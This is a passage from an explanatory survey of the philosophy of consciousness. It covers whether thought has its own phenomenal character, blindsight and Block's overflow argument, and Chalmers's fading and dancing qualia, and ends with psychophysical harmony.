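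That freedom is useful, because plus and quus may be a poor example once Mary knows *all* the physical facts. Carruthers and Veillet argue that the contents of thought don't produce the kind of gap that colours do. They say we can conceive of a physical copy of ourselves who sees red where we see green, but not of one who, when thinking that ducks are cute, has the experience we have when thinking that rabbits are cute. They conclude that thought has no feel of its own, since a feel ought to produce a gap. McClelland (2016), in *Gappiness and the Case for Liberalism About Phenomenal Properties*, accepts that we can't conceive of swapping the feels of thoughts, but denies that this is a fair test. He thinks it is enough that we can conceive of a copy whose thinking has no feel at all. If he is right, the best candidate for what Mary discovers is that the man's thinking feels like something,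 rather than that it feels like *plus*.

### Which advantages survive

Goff thought his argument was harder to answer than Jackson's. One reply to Jackson is that Mary gains only abilities when she sees red. Goff argued that this reply is harder to make about "plus", because Mary seems to rule out a real possibility, that the man means quus. He said the same about the reply that she learns an old fact in a new way.

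Saad traces this advantage to the way Goff tells the story. Goff's Mary knows only what is inside the man's head, so she has more left to find out, including physical facts about his surroundings. Jackson's Mary also rules something out if we say she learns that tomatoes look red to people and not grey. The feel of a thought might also seem to give a person fewer abilities than the look of red does, and Saad reports that he can't tell the feel of understanding "plus" from that of understanding "minus". But he doesn't rely on this, because he thinks cases like Marianna's already defeat the ability reply for colours.

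Saad finds the real advantages in three other replies to Jackson. One is the phenomenal concept strategy, which has to explain in physical terms the concept Mary uses when she thinks "so that's what red is like". This looked feasible as long as concepts seemed to be a matter of information processing. But if thinking has a feel, so does Mary's new thought, and the physicalist must explain that feel too, since it is plausibly part of what makes her concept the concept it is. Physicalists could say that we think about the feel of judging with another special concept, but the same question would arise about that concept, and Saad sees no independent reason to expect a physical answer.

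Papineau would presumably be happy to answer the same question each time it comes up. Saad accepts that a physicalist can use the strategy more modestly, as Balog does, to show that physicalism is consistent with the gap. Saad's argument counts against the hope of showing that the gap is just what physicalism predicts.

Russellian monists can say that Jackson's Mary was ignorant only because her physics lessons left out the inner nature of matter. We can make some sense of this for colours by imagining the redness that seems to cover a tomato as a quality inside the brain. Saad doubts that we can do the same for thought, because it is unclear what it would mean for hope, confusion or the meaning of "plus" to be a quality spread over anything. Russellian monists also face the *palette problem* of explaining how a few basic natures could produce a great variety of experiences. Colours can at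 least be arranged along a few dimensions, but nobody has found such an arrangement for thoughts.

*Edenic realism* is the view that the qualities we experience are out in the world, much as they seem to be. An Edenic realist can say that we expect Mary to learn something only because we wrongly picture tomatoes as lacking the redness we see. But it is hard to understand what it would mean for the feel of judging or wondering to be on the surfaces of things.

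Saad doesn't claim this refutes either view, and he admits that nobody has an intelligible account of how the feel of thinking fits into the physical world. A conservative would say there is no such account because thinking has no feel of its own.

### What this means for zombies and Mary

If thinking has a feel of its own, a zombie that says "rabbits have tails" doesn't have the conscious thought a person would express with those words. Smithies reached a similar conclusion by defining belief through conscious judgment. One half of separatism would then be false, because thinking of our kind could not occur without feeling. The zombie would remain as conceivable as before, and the epistemic gap would be wider, because we would have to ask both why a certain brain state feels like anything and why it is by its nature a thought about rabbits. Horgan and Tienson call this "the whole hard problem".

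The wider gap would both help and hurt dualists. Those who think that feelings have no physical effects would have to say that a mathematician's conscious understanding of a proof plays no part in what she writes down.

If thinking has no feel of its own, the zombie and knowledge arguments rest on sensation and emotion alone, which weakens them very little. Jackson's Mary learns what it is like to see a colour, and the experience of seeing the slightly greener patch of wallpaper is enough for the zombie argument.

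Physicalists can therefore answer that Saad's argument adds a premise that is much easier to doubt. Few people deny that red looks like something, but many careful people deny that thinking has any feel beyond imagery, inner speech and emotion, and Saad says that this feel is elusive. Parks (2022), in *Why Shouldn't We Think that Cognition Has Proprietary Phenomenal Character?*, argues that the main arguments for such a feel are mostly circular, since they rely on intuitions about thought that opponents don't share. Because both sides can explain how thinking feels, Parks prefers the simpler view, on which thought needs no feel of its own. Saad can reply that dualists may use both arguments, and that doubts about the second don't weaken the first.

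But physicalists can use this disagreement. If people can't tell by introspection whether a whole family of feelings exists, introspection is a less reliable guide to feeling than dualists tend to assume. A dualist may answer that nobody has this difficulty with toothache. Some liberals look for evidence beyond introspection, such as research on people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images but still think.

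## Blindsight and other conditions in which feeling and processing seem to separate

Zombies and Mary are imaginary, but some real people's brains seem to carry out part of seeing, hurting or remembering without the usual feeling. These people are not zombies, because their brains differ from other people's. But their cases may help to show whether feeling is a separate process in the human brain, or the same thing as noticing something, judging it and being ready to report it.

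### What people with blindsight can do

Most signals from the eyes go first to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. V1 in each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses V1 on the left goes blind on the right. In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues found that a patient known as DB, who said he saw nothing on his blind side, could still tell an X from an O there if they made him guess. Weiskrantz called this ability *blindsight*.

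Researchers have studied a man known as GY more than any other blindsight patient. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, reports that a traffic accident at age eight destroyed nearly all of V1 in GY's left hemisphere, sparing a small part that serves the centre of vision. As a boy, he used to walk into lamp posts on his right.

Experimenters usually test such patients by *forced choice*. They might flash a spot in one of two short intervals and ask which one it was in, and the patient must answer even if he thinks he is guessing. Someone who could not detect the spot would be right about half the time. In some conditions, GY got the direction of a moving stimulus right almost every time. In another experiment, he was told where black circles would flash, and at two places on his blind side he chose the right interval in 98% and 97% of trials. But he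 also reported being aware of something in 65% and 62% of those trials, so these scores do not show vision without awareness. The important cases are those in which he did well but reported almost no awareness.

### Is it only poor eyesight?

Phillips argues that people with blindsight consciously see the things they guess correctly, but don't report seeing them because their vision is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight. He uses signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it.

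According to this theory, a flash strengthens a signal in the visual system, but the signal also varies at random, even without a flash. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average signal with a flash and without one, measured in standard deviations of the random variation. The observer also sets a *criterion*, the signal strength above which they say "yes, I saw something".

Suppose an observer's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5, and they say "yes" only if the signal is at least two standard deviations above the midpoint between its average with a flash and its average without one. They will report about 11% of the flashes. But if they have to choose which of two intervals contained the flash, and they pick the one with the stronger signal, they will be right about 86% of the time. They would look like someone with blindsight, although a single signal explains both results.

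Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured the response criterion of GY, a patient with blindsight. They found that it was cautious when he had to say whether a stimulus had appeared, and close to neutral when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. His answers also depended on the wording of the question. In an experiment by Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth, GY reported almost none of the bright spots on his blind side when he had to press a button if he "saw" something. When they asked him to press it if he was "aware" of something, he reported spots across large parts of the same area.

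In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that blindsight patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast, high-contrast ones. They base their case for blindsight on an experiment in which the patient GY discriminated faint stimuli on his good side and stronger ones on his blind side, so that he did equally well on both. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, which suggests that he was not simply more cautious about the blind one. But his bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the blind side.

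Phillips had already objected that equal scores don't imply equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lit lamp whether a traffic light means stop, and do as well as a driver who sees the red. If GY's experiences on his blind side are strange, he may have a separate and more cautious standard for calling them awareness. Michel and Lau think this is ad hoc unless Phillips can say how the experiences differ. They also argue that a vague sense that *something* is there cannot explain how a patient knows whether a line is vertical, and that patients might get such a sense from their own eye movements.

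Their other reply is that a cautious criterion might belong to perception, not to the decision about what to say. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't then have faint experiences of elephants. So sensory activity may have to reach a certain level before it produces any experience, and GY's may fall short of it. Phillips finds this extra threshold unnecessary. Signal detection theory alone cannot settle the question, because a high threshold for experience and a high threshold for reporting can produce the same answers.

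### Newer studies of people with damage to V1

Later researchers have mostly tried either to get better reports or to do without them. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues had already taken the first approach in *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008). Their patient GR showed ordinary blindsight in two experiments, but a third suggested that her correct answers came from severely degraded conscious vision. *Neural Patterns of Conscious Visual Awareness in the Riddoch Syndrome* reports a similar result for a patient called ST, whose ability to tell which way things were moving corresponded closely to his awareness of the movement.

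In *Dissociation between Objective and Subjective Perceptual Experiences*, Garric and colleagues (2019) let seventeen patients say they had "felt" something without having to claim they saw it. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) report in *The Nature of Blindsight* that about half the patients could sense when a stimulus was there but did no better than chance on forced-choice tests. The researchers call this *blindsense*. It seems to be the reverse of blindsight, though its existence is still disputed.

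Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for signs of awareness in the pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements of eight patients. All eight reported some experience on the blind side, four of them often and four in fewer than a tenth of trials. One patient who often reported experience said that his blind area looked like static on an old television. With one exception, the eyes responded to the stimuli in patients who often reported awareness and not in those who seldom did.

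The remaining patient seldom reported anything, but her eyes responded to the stimuli. Phillips could say that she was aware of more than she reported, and Michel and Lau could say that her brain processed the stimuli unconsciously. The eye measures can't show which view is right, because the researchers tested those measures against patients' reports. In the main task, patients responded only when they noticed a target, so the results don't show whether those who noticed little would have guessed well if asked.

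It is therefore still unclear whether anyone has blindsight with no experience. There is better evidence for partial separation. GY's reports of awareness differed far more between the two sides of his visual field than his accuracy did, and both camps have to explain that difference.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, distinguishes two things that people call consciousness. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. It is *access-conscious* if its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. GY can't use information from his blind side unless someone makes him guess. Block argues that, even if GY also has no experience on that side, it would confuse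 the two kinds of consciousness to conclude that the purpose of experience is to let people use what they see.

On Block's definitions, ordinary seeing is both phenomenally conscious and access-conscious, and blindsight is neither. A patient who has to be prompted to guess does not have the information ready for use, and so lacks access to it in Block's sense. The patient GY's difficulty in using the information could come from this missing access, so it doesn't show what the missing feeling would have done. Blindsight is also compatible with the type-A physicalist claim that feeling just *is* access, since both are absent together.

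Block therefore imagines *superblindsight*. A patient learns to prompt himself to guess, and eventually the answers simply come to him, as the solution to a problem may pop into someone's head. He knows there is an X on his blind side, and he can mention it or act on it, but he says knowing this is quite unlike seeing an X on his good side. If this is possible, access can occur without feeling. Block does not claim that anyone has superblindsight.

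Dennett objected that the patient has so little information that we don't need to mention feeling to explain how he differs from someone who sees. The patient knows only that there is an X, but someone who sees one also learns its size, colour, position and many other details. If the patient had all these details, it would be less obvious that he wasn't seeing. Kauffmann (2004) denies that superblindsight is an example of access without feeling, and proposes a stricter account of access, on which a person must be reflectively aware of the experience. A defender of Block may answer that this builds feeling into the definition of access, which makes it impossible to ask whether access can occur without feeling.

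### More feeling than anyone can report

Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh*, argues for separation in the other direction. His main evidence is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all or nearly all the letters but could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the grid vanished, and its pitch indicated which row to report. They could name nearly all the letters in whichever row he chose.

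Since people didn't know beforehand which row they would have to report, information about every row must have persisted after the grid disappeared. Block explains this by proposing that people experienced the particular shape of almost every letter, but that working memory, the small store we use for reasoning and reporting, could hold only about four. On this view, feeling *overflows* access.

| Case | Is there feeling, according to Block? | Is there access? |
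|---|---|---|
| Seeing a letter and naming it | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary blindsight | Apparently not | No |
| Superblindsight (imaginary) | No | Yes |
| A letter in Sperling's grid that never reaches working memory | Yes | No |

The last row is controversial. The experiment shows that information about all the letters survived briefly, but it may have been unconscious until the tone directed attention to it. People's conviction that they saw every letter might then come from a vaguer experience of seeing a grid full of letters. Phillips (2015) notes that many critics dispute Block's reading, and Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, interprets the data without separating feeling from access.

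Someone who thinks that feeling consists in access can also accept that people felt every letter. Any row was available if the tone cued it, so perhaps feeling requires only that each item *could* enter working memory. Block's argument needs a stronger sense of access than this, while a defender of the type-A view has to explain why availability is enough for feeling.

Block recognises that it is hard to test for feelings that people can't report. He discusses a patient, GK, who denied seeing a face although a brain area that specialises in faces was active. If we use only reports as evidence, we must either say that GK had no experience of the face or admit that we cannot know. Block thinks we should instead choose the theory that makes the best sense of all the data, as astronomers do when they estimate how much instrument errors affect their measurements of the moon. His own theory combines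 psychological evidence that experience overflows access with evidence that the two rely on different brain mechanisms.

This is a reasonable method, but the theory we choose will depend on how much weight we give to reports. Chalmers, who agrees with Block that feeling is distinct from access, thinks that reports and similar abilities will always be our primary evidence. So two researchers can accept the same data and still disagree about GK.

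### Testing two theories against each other

Some neuroscientists have had supporters of rival theories agree on a test in advance. The Cogitate Consortium reported the best-known attempt in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). According to the workspace theory, which develops Baars's global workspace, the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain is central to sharing the information that people are conscious of. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect the physical basis of experience to lie mainly towards the back of the brain.

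The consortium tested 256 people, using functional MRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head and, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for half a second, a second or a second and a half, and watched for particular targets. Supporters of the two theories had made different predictions:

- **Where the content appears.** The researchers tried to work out from brain activity what a person was looking at. Workspace theorists expected the prefrontal cortex to carry this information, and integrated information theorists expected the back of the brain to be enough.
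- **How long it lasts.** Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture was there.
- **Which areas act together.** Workspace theorists expected a brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas, while integrated information theorists expected lasting synchrony among areas at the back.

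The results only partly matched each side's predictions. Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex both carried information about the pictures, and some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. But the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony at the back that integrated information theorists expected. They also generally found no second burst of activity when the picture vanished, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features that people saw.

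If a person keeps seeing a picture for as long as it is shown, the lasting activity in visual areas seems to match the experience better than the brief activity at the front of the brain. This gives some encouragement to people who separate feeling from access. But the participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment did not compare feeling with its absence. A visual area could also track a picture without being where the experience occurs. The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) describes a preprint reporting that awareness of an image doesn't always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it.

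### Pain that people don't mind

Some people with brain damage say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it, a condition called *pain asymbolia*. Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six such patients in *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988). All six had damage on one side of the brain that included the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. They could feel painful stimuli normally, but they did not pull away, react with the usual distress or learn to protect themselves.

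One interpretation is that their pain has lost its unpleasantness but kept its sensory quality. If so, the hurt of pain has at least two parts, and only one of them is tied to wanting it to stop. The patients were also unmoved by verbal threats and threatening gestures. The philosopher Colin Klein instead takes this as evidence that they have stopped caring about their bodies in the ordinary way, which would affect their response to pain without changing the pain itself.

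On either interpretation, pain can occur without much of its usual functional role. That is a problem for the simplest functionalism, on which anyone in pain must want it to end, but there are more careful versions. David Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and does not make him want it to end. Lewis said the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays pain's usual role in human beings generally. Dennett could say instead that the patients have lost some of the reactions that make up hurting, and so hurt less than before, even though they still call what they feel "pain". Six patients' words and gestures are not enough to decide between these descriptions.

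### Remembering without pictures

People with *aphantasia* can't form mental images at will, usually from birth. In *Quantifying Aphantasia through Drawing*, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) asked 61 of them, and a comparison group with ordinary imagery, to study photographs of rooms and draw them from memory. Online volunteers scored the drawings. The people with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they placed objects as accurately as the comparison group and added fewer that weren't in the photographs. The groups did equally well when copying the photographs, so the differences were not due to drawing skill.

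This shows that people can remember a good deal about a scene without picturing it. But perhaps people with aphantasia do form images and simply fail to notice them, as Phillips thinks people with blindsight fail to acknowledge what they see. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this in *The Blind Mind* (2018). When each eye views a different pattern, people see one pattern at a time, and most are more likely to see whichever one they have just imagined. Imagining a pattern had almost no such effect on the study's fifteen participants with aphantasia, which suggests that they really lack sensory images.

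Aphantasia therefore separates one kind of feeling from one kind of thinking more convincingly than blindsight does, though the separation is limited. The participants still saw the photographs when they looked at them, and many people with aphantasia have inner speech. So their thinking may still come with sensory feelings, and may also have a feel of its own, as believers in cognitive phenomenology claim.

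### Why a divided brain is not a zombie

Each of these conditions goes with a physical difference. GY's missing V1 is visible on a brain scan. In *Voxel-Based Lesion-Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, Willis, Hameed and colleagues compared scans from 39 patients with damage to the visual cortex and found that their remaining vision depended on the nerve fibres next to an area that processes movement. Physicalists and dualists like Chalmers both expect such differences, so even perfect evidence of unconscious vision would not favour either side.

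The evidence matters more to those who identify feeling with a particular mental function. If a patient can discriminate lines and feel nothing, then feeling is not simply the ability to discriminate, but few type-A physicalists think it is. Many say that feeling is some wider access to information, or the judgment that one is having an experience. Ordinary blindsight fits these views, since patients lack the access and deny the experience. Overflow would be a greater threat, because if people feel letters without having access to them or judging that they feel them, these views are false.

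But even that would leave type-A physicalism with other options, because feeling might consist in some other function, perhaps one that the visual cortex performs before anything reaches working memory. Victor Lamme, for example, thinks we should define consciousness as *recurrent processing*, in which higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. If he or Block is right that feeling and access have separate mechanisms, both are still brain mechanisms, and a zombie would have both. We could then ask whether the mechanism for feeling might have worked in the same way without any feeling. Block asks a similar question about an earlier theory that linked consciousness to rhythmic brain activity. He asks why that activity couldn't occur without consciousness, but doesn't claim that it could.

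Extending blindsight step by step would not give us a zombie. We could imagine it spreading from half the visual field to the whole, becoming superblindsight, and then having counterparts in hearing, touch and pain. This may help someone to imagine a creature that copes well and feels nothing. But a person with superblindsight correctly says that he sees nothing on his blind side, whereas a zombie insists that it sees everything. To turn him into a zombie, we would have to restore the missing brain tissue and all the judgments that go with ordinary sight, and physicalists and most dualists agree that in our world this would restore his sight as well.

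## Neurons replaced one by one, and feeling as a fundamental property

If surgeons could rebuild GY's lost visual cortex from living tissue, he would presumably see on his right side again. It is harder to say whether he would if they rebuilt it from silicon chips. Chalmers thinks that feeling is a fundamental property and that zombies are possible, but he still argues that GY would see.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a principle of *organisational invariance*. Under this principle, if a system has feelings, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same feelings, whatever it is made of. Two systems share an organisation if they have corresponding parts that affect one another in corresponding ways, in enough detail to guarantee the same behaviour. Chalmers thinks that matching a brain neuron by neuron is probably enough.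 The parts must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin doesn't share his waking brother's experiences.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers supposes that the principle is false and that a silicon copy of a person, which he calls Robot, feels nothing. He imagines the original person at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms and hearing the crowd shout. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical inputs with the same outputs. Then they replace its neighbour and, because two chips can signal to each other digitally, remove the converters between them. They carry on until no neurons remain. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes, and the result is a copy of Robot.

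If Robot feels nothing, the feelings must have disappeared at some point. They might vanish all at once, so that swapping one neuron for a chip and back would switch them all off and on. Chalmers finds this very unlikely, because in every basic law physicists know, a tiny change in one quantity never makes another quantity jump. Any particular place for the jump, such as after half the neurons, would also be arbitrary.

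Otherwise the feelings fade. Chalmers calls someone partway through the process Joe. Joe sees the uniforms as pale pink, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a twinge. But he says the red is dazzling and complains about the noise. He also *judges* that the red is dazzling, in the sense of "judge" in which zombies make judgments. Joe is awake, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers accepts that this is conceivable, but thinks it much more likely that the chips make no difference to feeling. In that case Robot feels everything the original person felt.

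In John Searle's version, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be this new belief or the panic. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done if he were enjoying the game, and Searle doesn't think that the chips have beliefs.

The surgeons could replace the neurons with people instead of chips, which would produce something like Block's crowd that does the work of a brain. Chalmers therefore concludes that the crowd would very probably feel something. Some critics doubt that anything except a neuron could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, silicon copies would be impossible, but the principle could still be true, because it applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation.

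### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument does not rule out that a silicon copy might see blue where the original person sees red. People at the intermediate stages of replacement could see intermediate colours, as vivid and varied as they say, so none would be as mistaken as Joe. Chalmers has another argument against this possibility.

Suppose the surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time. An experience can't change from red to blue in ten steps that are each too small to notice, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The brains just before and just after that step differ only in that one has a silicon circuit where the other has neurons. Now the surgeons install a copy of that circuit in the earlier brain, beside the neurons that do the same job, with a switch that determines which of the two affects the rest of the brain.

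When someone flips the switch, an apple that looked red to this person looks blue, and flipping the switch back makes it look red again. But the two circuits do the same job, so the person carries on as before and doesn't notice the change, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes. He adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly. If feelings depended on such details and not only on organisation, the colours we experience might be changing all the time without our noticing.

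Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't exclude very small differences. A copy might see a slightly darker red than the original, because the steps between the two shades could each be too small to notice. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now thinks the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

### Why zombies remain possible

Neither argument shows that zombies are impossible. Both rely on the generalisation that rational, attentive people are mostly right about what they feel, which is a claim about our world and might not hold under other laws of nature.

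Even if Joe's situation were contradictory, the argument would prove only that if one system with a certain organisation has feelings, every other system with that organisation does too. We know from experience that some systems with the right organisation have feelings. In a zombie world none of them do, so such a world is consistent with the argument's conclusion.

Chalmers calls his conclusion *nonreductive functionalism*. On this view, organisation determines feeling by a law of nature, and under other laws the same organisation could exist with different feelings or none. Feeling can therefore be a fundamental property even though, in our world, nothing could have a person's functional organisation without a person's feelings. A physicalist can accept the replacement arguments too, and add that feeling *is* the organisation.

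### Must a conscious person notice the change?

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, compares feeling with heat. A computer can simulate a furnace in complete detail without warming the house. Chalmers agrees that flying and digestion depend on more than organisation, and Harnad thinks feeling may too. We can see that the planets in a simulation aren't moving, but only the person who has a feeling can tell that it is there, and Chalmers has stipulated that this person will say the same things whichever circuit is running. Harnad concludes that Chalmers's premise already assumes his conclusion.

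This is a good objection to Chalmers's remark that he would become more convinced if he tried the switch himself and reported no change. He would make the same report whether or not his experience changed, so the report is not evidence. But Chalmers's main argument is that a conscious person could hardly miss such a change. Harnad's clearest example is a switch between feeling and not feeling, which would leave nobody to notice the difference, but Chalmers changes only a tenth of the brain, and the person stays conscious throughout.

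Missing the change may be less strange than it first seems. To notice that the apple has turned from red to blue, the person must compare how it looks with how they remember it looking. If remembering a colour uses the circuit that the surgeons switched, the remembered apple will turn blue too. Chalmers can reply that we would still expect the change itself to be striking.

Block has a different objection. Chalmers describes Joe as healthy because his brain's organisation is normal. Block replies that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and that judging his health by organisation alone begs the question. People with Anton syndrome have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because these people's reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But our evidence that healthy people judge their feelings correctly comes from people whose brains contain no chips.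 So anyone who doesn't trust Robot's reports of its feelings needs a reason to trust Joe's.

Mogensen argues that Joe may never see pale pink. If someone gradually replaced the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, at some stage there would be no definite answer to whether it was still a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never become a bronze of anybody else. If a conscious experience is essentially a pattern of *brain* activity, the same could happen as chips replace neurons. There would come a stage with no definite answer to whether the original vivid experience was still occurring, but no fainter experience would take its place, so Joe would not mistake pink for red.

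Some philosophers think that every vague boundary has an exact location that we cannot discover. Mogensen also offers them the example of a sentence about bright yellow socks, rewritten in fainter and fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. A vivid experience could likewise end without first becoming dull.

Mogensen's reply relies on two disputed assumptions. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers doubts. The other is that an experience depends on an overall pattern of brain activity, so that the parts of the brain that handle sound, for example, produce no experience by themselves. Without the second assumption, the surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would end up blind but certain that he could see. Chalmers claims only that his arguments show that anyone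 who denies organisational invariance must accept things that are hard to believe, and Mogensen's two assumptions give a fair idea of what those are.

### What different fundamental views imply about zombies

Chalmers expects organisational invariance, which is not itself a basic law, to follow from a deeper theory. Philosophers who think feeling is fundamental disagree about what that theory would be like and give different accounts of zombies.

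| View | Zombies under our laws | Zombies in other possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism on which feelings have no physical effects | Impossible | Possible, with physical events running just as they do here |
| Dualism on which feelings affect the brain | Impossible | Possible if something else has the effects that feelings have here |
| Russellian monism | Impossible | Possible if the copy shares only the structure of our physics, but not if it shares the inner nature of matter too |

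Dualists believe in *psychophysical laws*, basic laws of nature that link physical states with feelings. If feelings have no physical effects, removing these laws gives us a zombie world. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart complained that such laws would have an odd "smell", because they would apply to complicated patterns of firing neurons, whereas the basic laws of physics apply to simple things.

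On *interactionist* dualism, feelings also affect the brain, so a zombie usually needs something else to produce those effects. Saad's *delegatory dualism*, set out in *A dualist theory of experience*, might not require a substitute. It includes a law by which a physical state passes its causal role to an experience with matching effects. In a world without this law, the physical state would presumably produce those effects itself.

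Russellian monists place feeling, or something that gives rise to it, in the inner nature of matter. Many of them are *panpsychists*, who think that consciousness is everywhere in the physical world. On their view, the inner nature of an electron is some extremely simple feeling, but they don't claim that the electron thinks. Other Russellian monists think that the inner natures of matter aren't feelings but produce feelings when they combine in the right way.

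Panpsychists then have to explain how tiny feelings add up to a person's experience. Philosophers call this the *combination problem*. William James illustrated it in 1890 with twelve men, each thinking of one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. In the same way, billions of particles with simple feelings don't obviously amount to one person who smells coffee while listening to the radio.

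The *palette problem*, which Saad raised about the feel of thinking, applies to colours, tastes and itches too. Physicists describe particles using a short list of properties, such as mass, charge and spin, so there are presumably only a few inner natures to produce all these feelings. A printer gets thousands of colours from four inks, but only because the dots affect someone's eyes together, and inner natures have no viewer to blend them.

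The combination problem affects the zombie argument too. We seem able to conceive of a body in which every particle has its simple feeling but the person as a whole feels nothing. If whatever is conceivable is possible, as Chalmers argues, then the inner natures don't guarantee a person's feelings any more than physical structure does. The monist can add a law that links the particles' feelings to the person's, which brings the view close to dualism, or say that the case seems conceivable only because we don't know what the inner natures are like.

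### Why does pain go with avoidance?

The replacement arguments assume that feelings and judgments match in our world. If feeling could have been linked to function differently, it is surprising that feelings and judgments match so well. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, call this match *psychophysical harmony*.

A mismatched world would have the same physics as ours but different psychophysical laws. When a woman there touches a hot stove, her brain enters the same state that a burn produces in our world. She pulls her hand away, says "That was horrible" and warns her children about the stove. But in her world this brain state comes with intense pleasure, and the state produced by eating chocolate comes with agony. She avoids burns even though she enjoys them, and she keeps eating chocolate and giving it to her children as a treat even though eating it is agony for her. To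 an observer, her life looks exactly like that of her counterpart in our world.

If such a world is conceivable, so are many others, including one in which every physical state goes with the same buzzing noise. Only a few of the possible laws linking physical states to feelings would give people feelings that suit their behaviour. We also seem lucky that our remarks about feelings are true, though some of this luck is only apparent, because a word can get its meaning from the feeling that goes with it. If tomatoes looked green to everyone, "the way red things look" would refer to that look, and people would still use the phrase correctly. But the woman who calls her pleasure horrible is wrong, and people who heard only a buzz would be wrong to say that red looks more like orange than like green.

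Evolution explains why animals have a brain state that makes them avoid burns, but not why this state hurts. Natural selection can't change the basic laws, and it would have produced the same bodies in the mismatched world.

Interactionists can say that pain makes us pull away because it hurts, but Cutter and Crummett argue that this isn't enough, since other laws could have made pleasure cause the same movement. They imagine a machine that prints "HIGH" when it makes a high note and "LOUD" when it makes a loud one. Knowing that the sounds influence the printing wouldn't explain why the words fit the sounds, because the pitch might have affected only the length of the words.

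In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch argues that pain, because of how it feels, necessarily makes people *try* to avoid it. If so, part of the mismatched world is incoherent, because the woman can't be in agony and simply welcome it. Cutter and Crummett grant that pain having very different effects within the mind is at least hard to conceive. But they say we can easily conceive of it having other *physical* effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch's proposal therefore explains why pain goes with trying to escape, but not why trying to escape moves the right muscles.

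Pain might instead be bad only because we avoid it, in which case its badness could never conflict with our behaviour. Cutter and Crummett reply that if a mind without a body had the same experience as someone being tortured, that would be bad too, even though no behaviour would make it so.

Their own explanation is that the laws come from God or some other tendency towards value in the universe. They illustrate the reasoning with made-up numbers. Suppose harmony is fifty times as likely if God exists as it is if the universe has no purpose, and that before considering harmony, God's existence seemed a tenth as probable as a purposeless universe. The evidence of harmony would then make God's existence five times as probable as a purposeless universe. But nobody knows how to assign probabilities to possible psychophysical laws, and the philosopher Adam Pautz asks why the amount of suffering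 in the world isn't equally good evidence for a God who loves suffering.

Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, argues that panpsychists can make harmony, the match between what creatures feel and what they do, less surprising without explaining it. If rocks and stars have experiences, most experiences probably have nothing to do with what their subjects do, and animals are among the few exceptions. Harmony in animals is then less surprising, just as a monkey typing a sonnet is less surprising if countless other monkeys have typed nonsense. The argument requires an enormous number of mismatched minds that nobody has detected, and Saad leaves open whether panpsychism is true.

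Dualists might reply that every theory leaves some match unexplained, but they still have an extra coincidence to explain. In *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, for example, Cutter and Saad ask why the laws of nature apply to anything in the universe at all, when they might have been as irrelevant to it as the rules of chess are to a game of Go. Physicalists and dualists both face that problem.

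Physicalists can say that pain is the state that makes us avoid things, so there are not two things to match. Cutter and Crummett reply with an analogy. If you arrived on an island fairly sure that nobody could move its boulders, but found them in a neat circle, you would have reason to doubt that they were immovable. Similarly, they argue, finding that pain goes with avoidance should make us doubt that pain is identical with a functional state, because we could not have known beforehand which functional state it would be.

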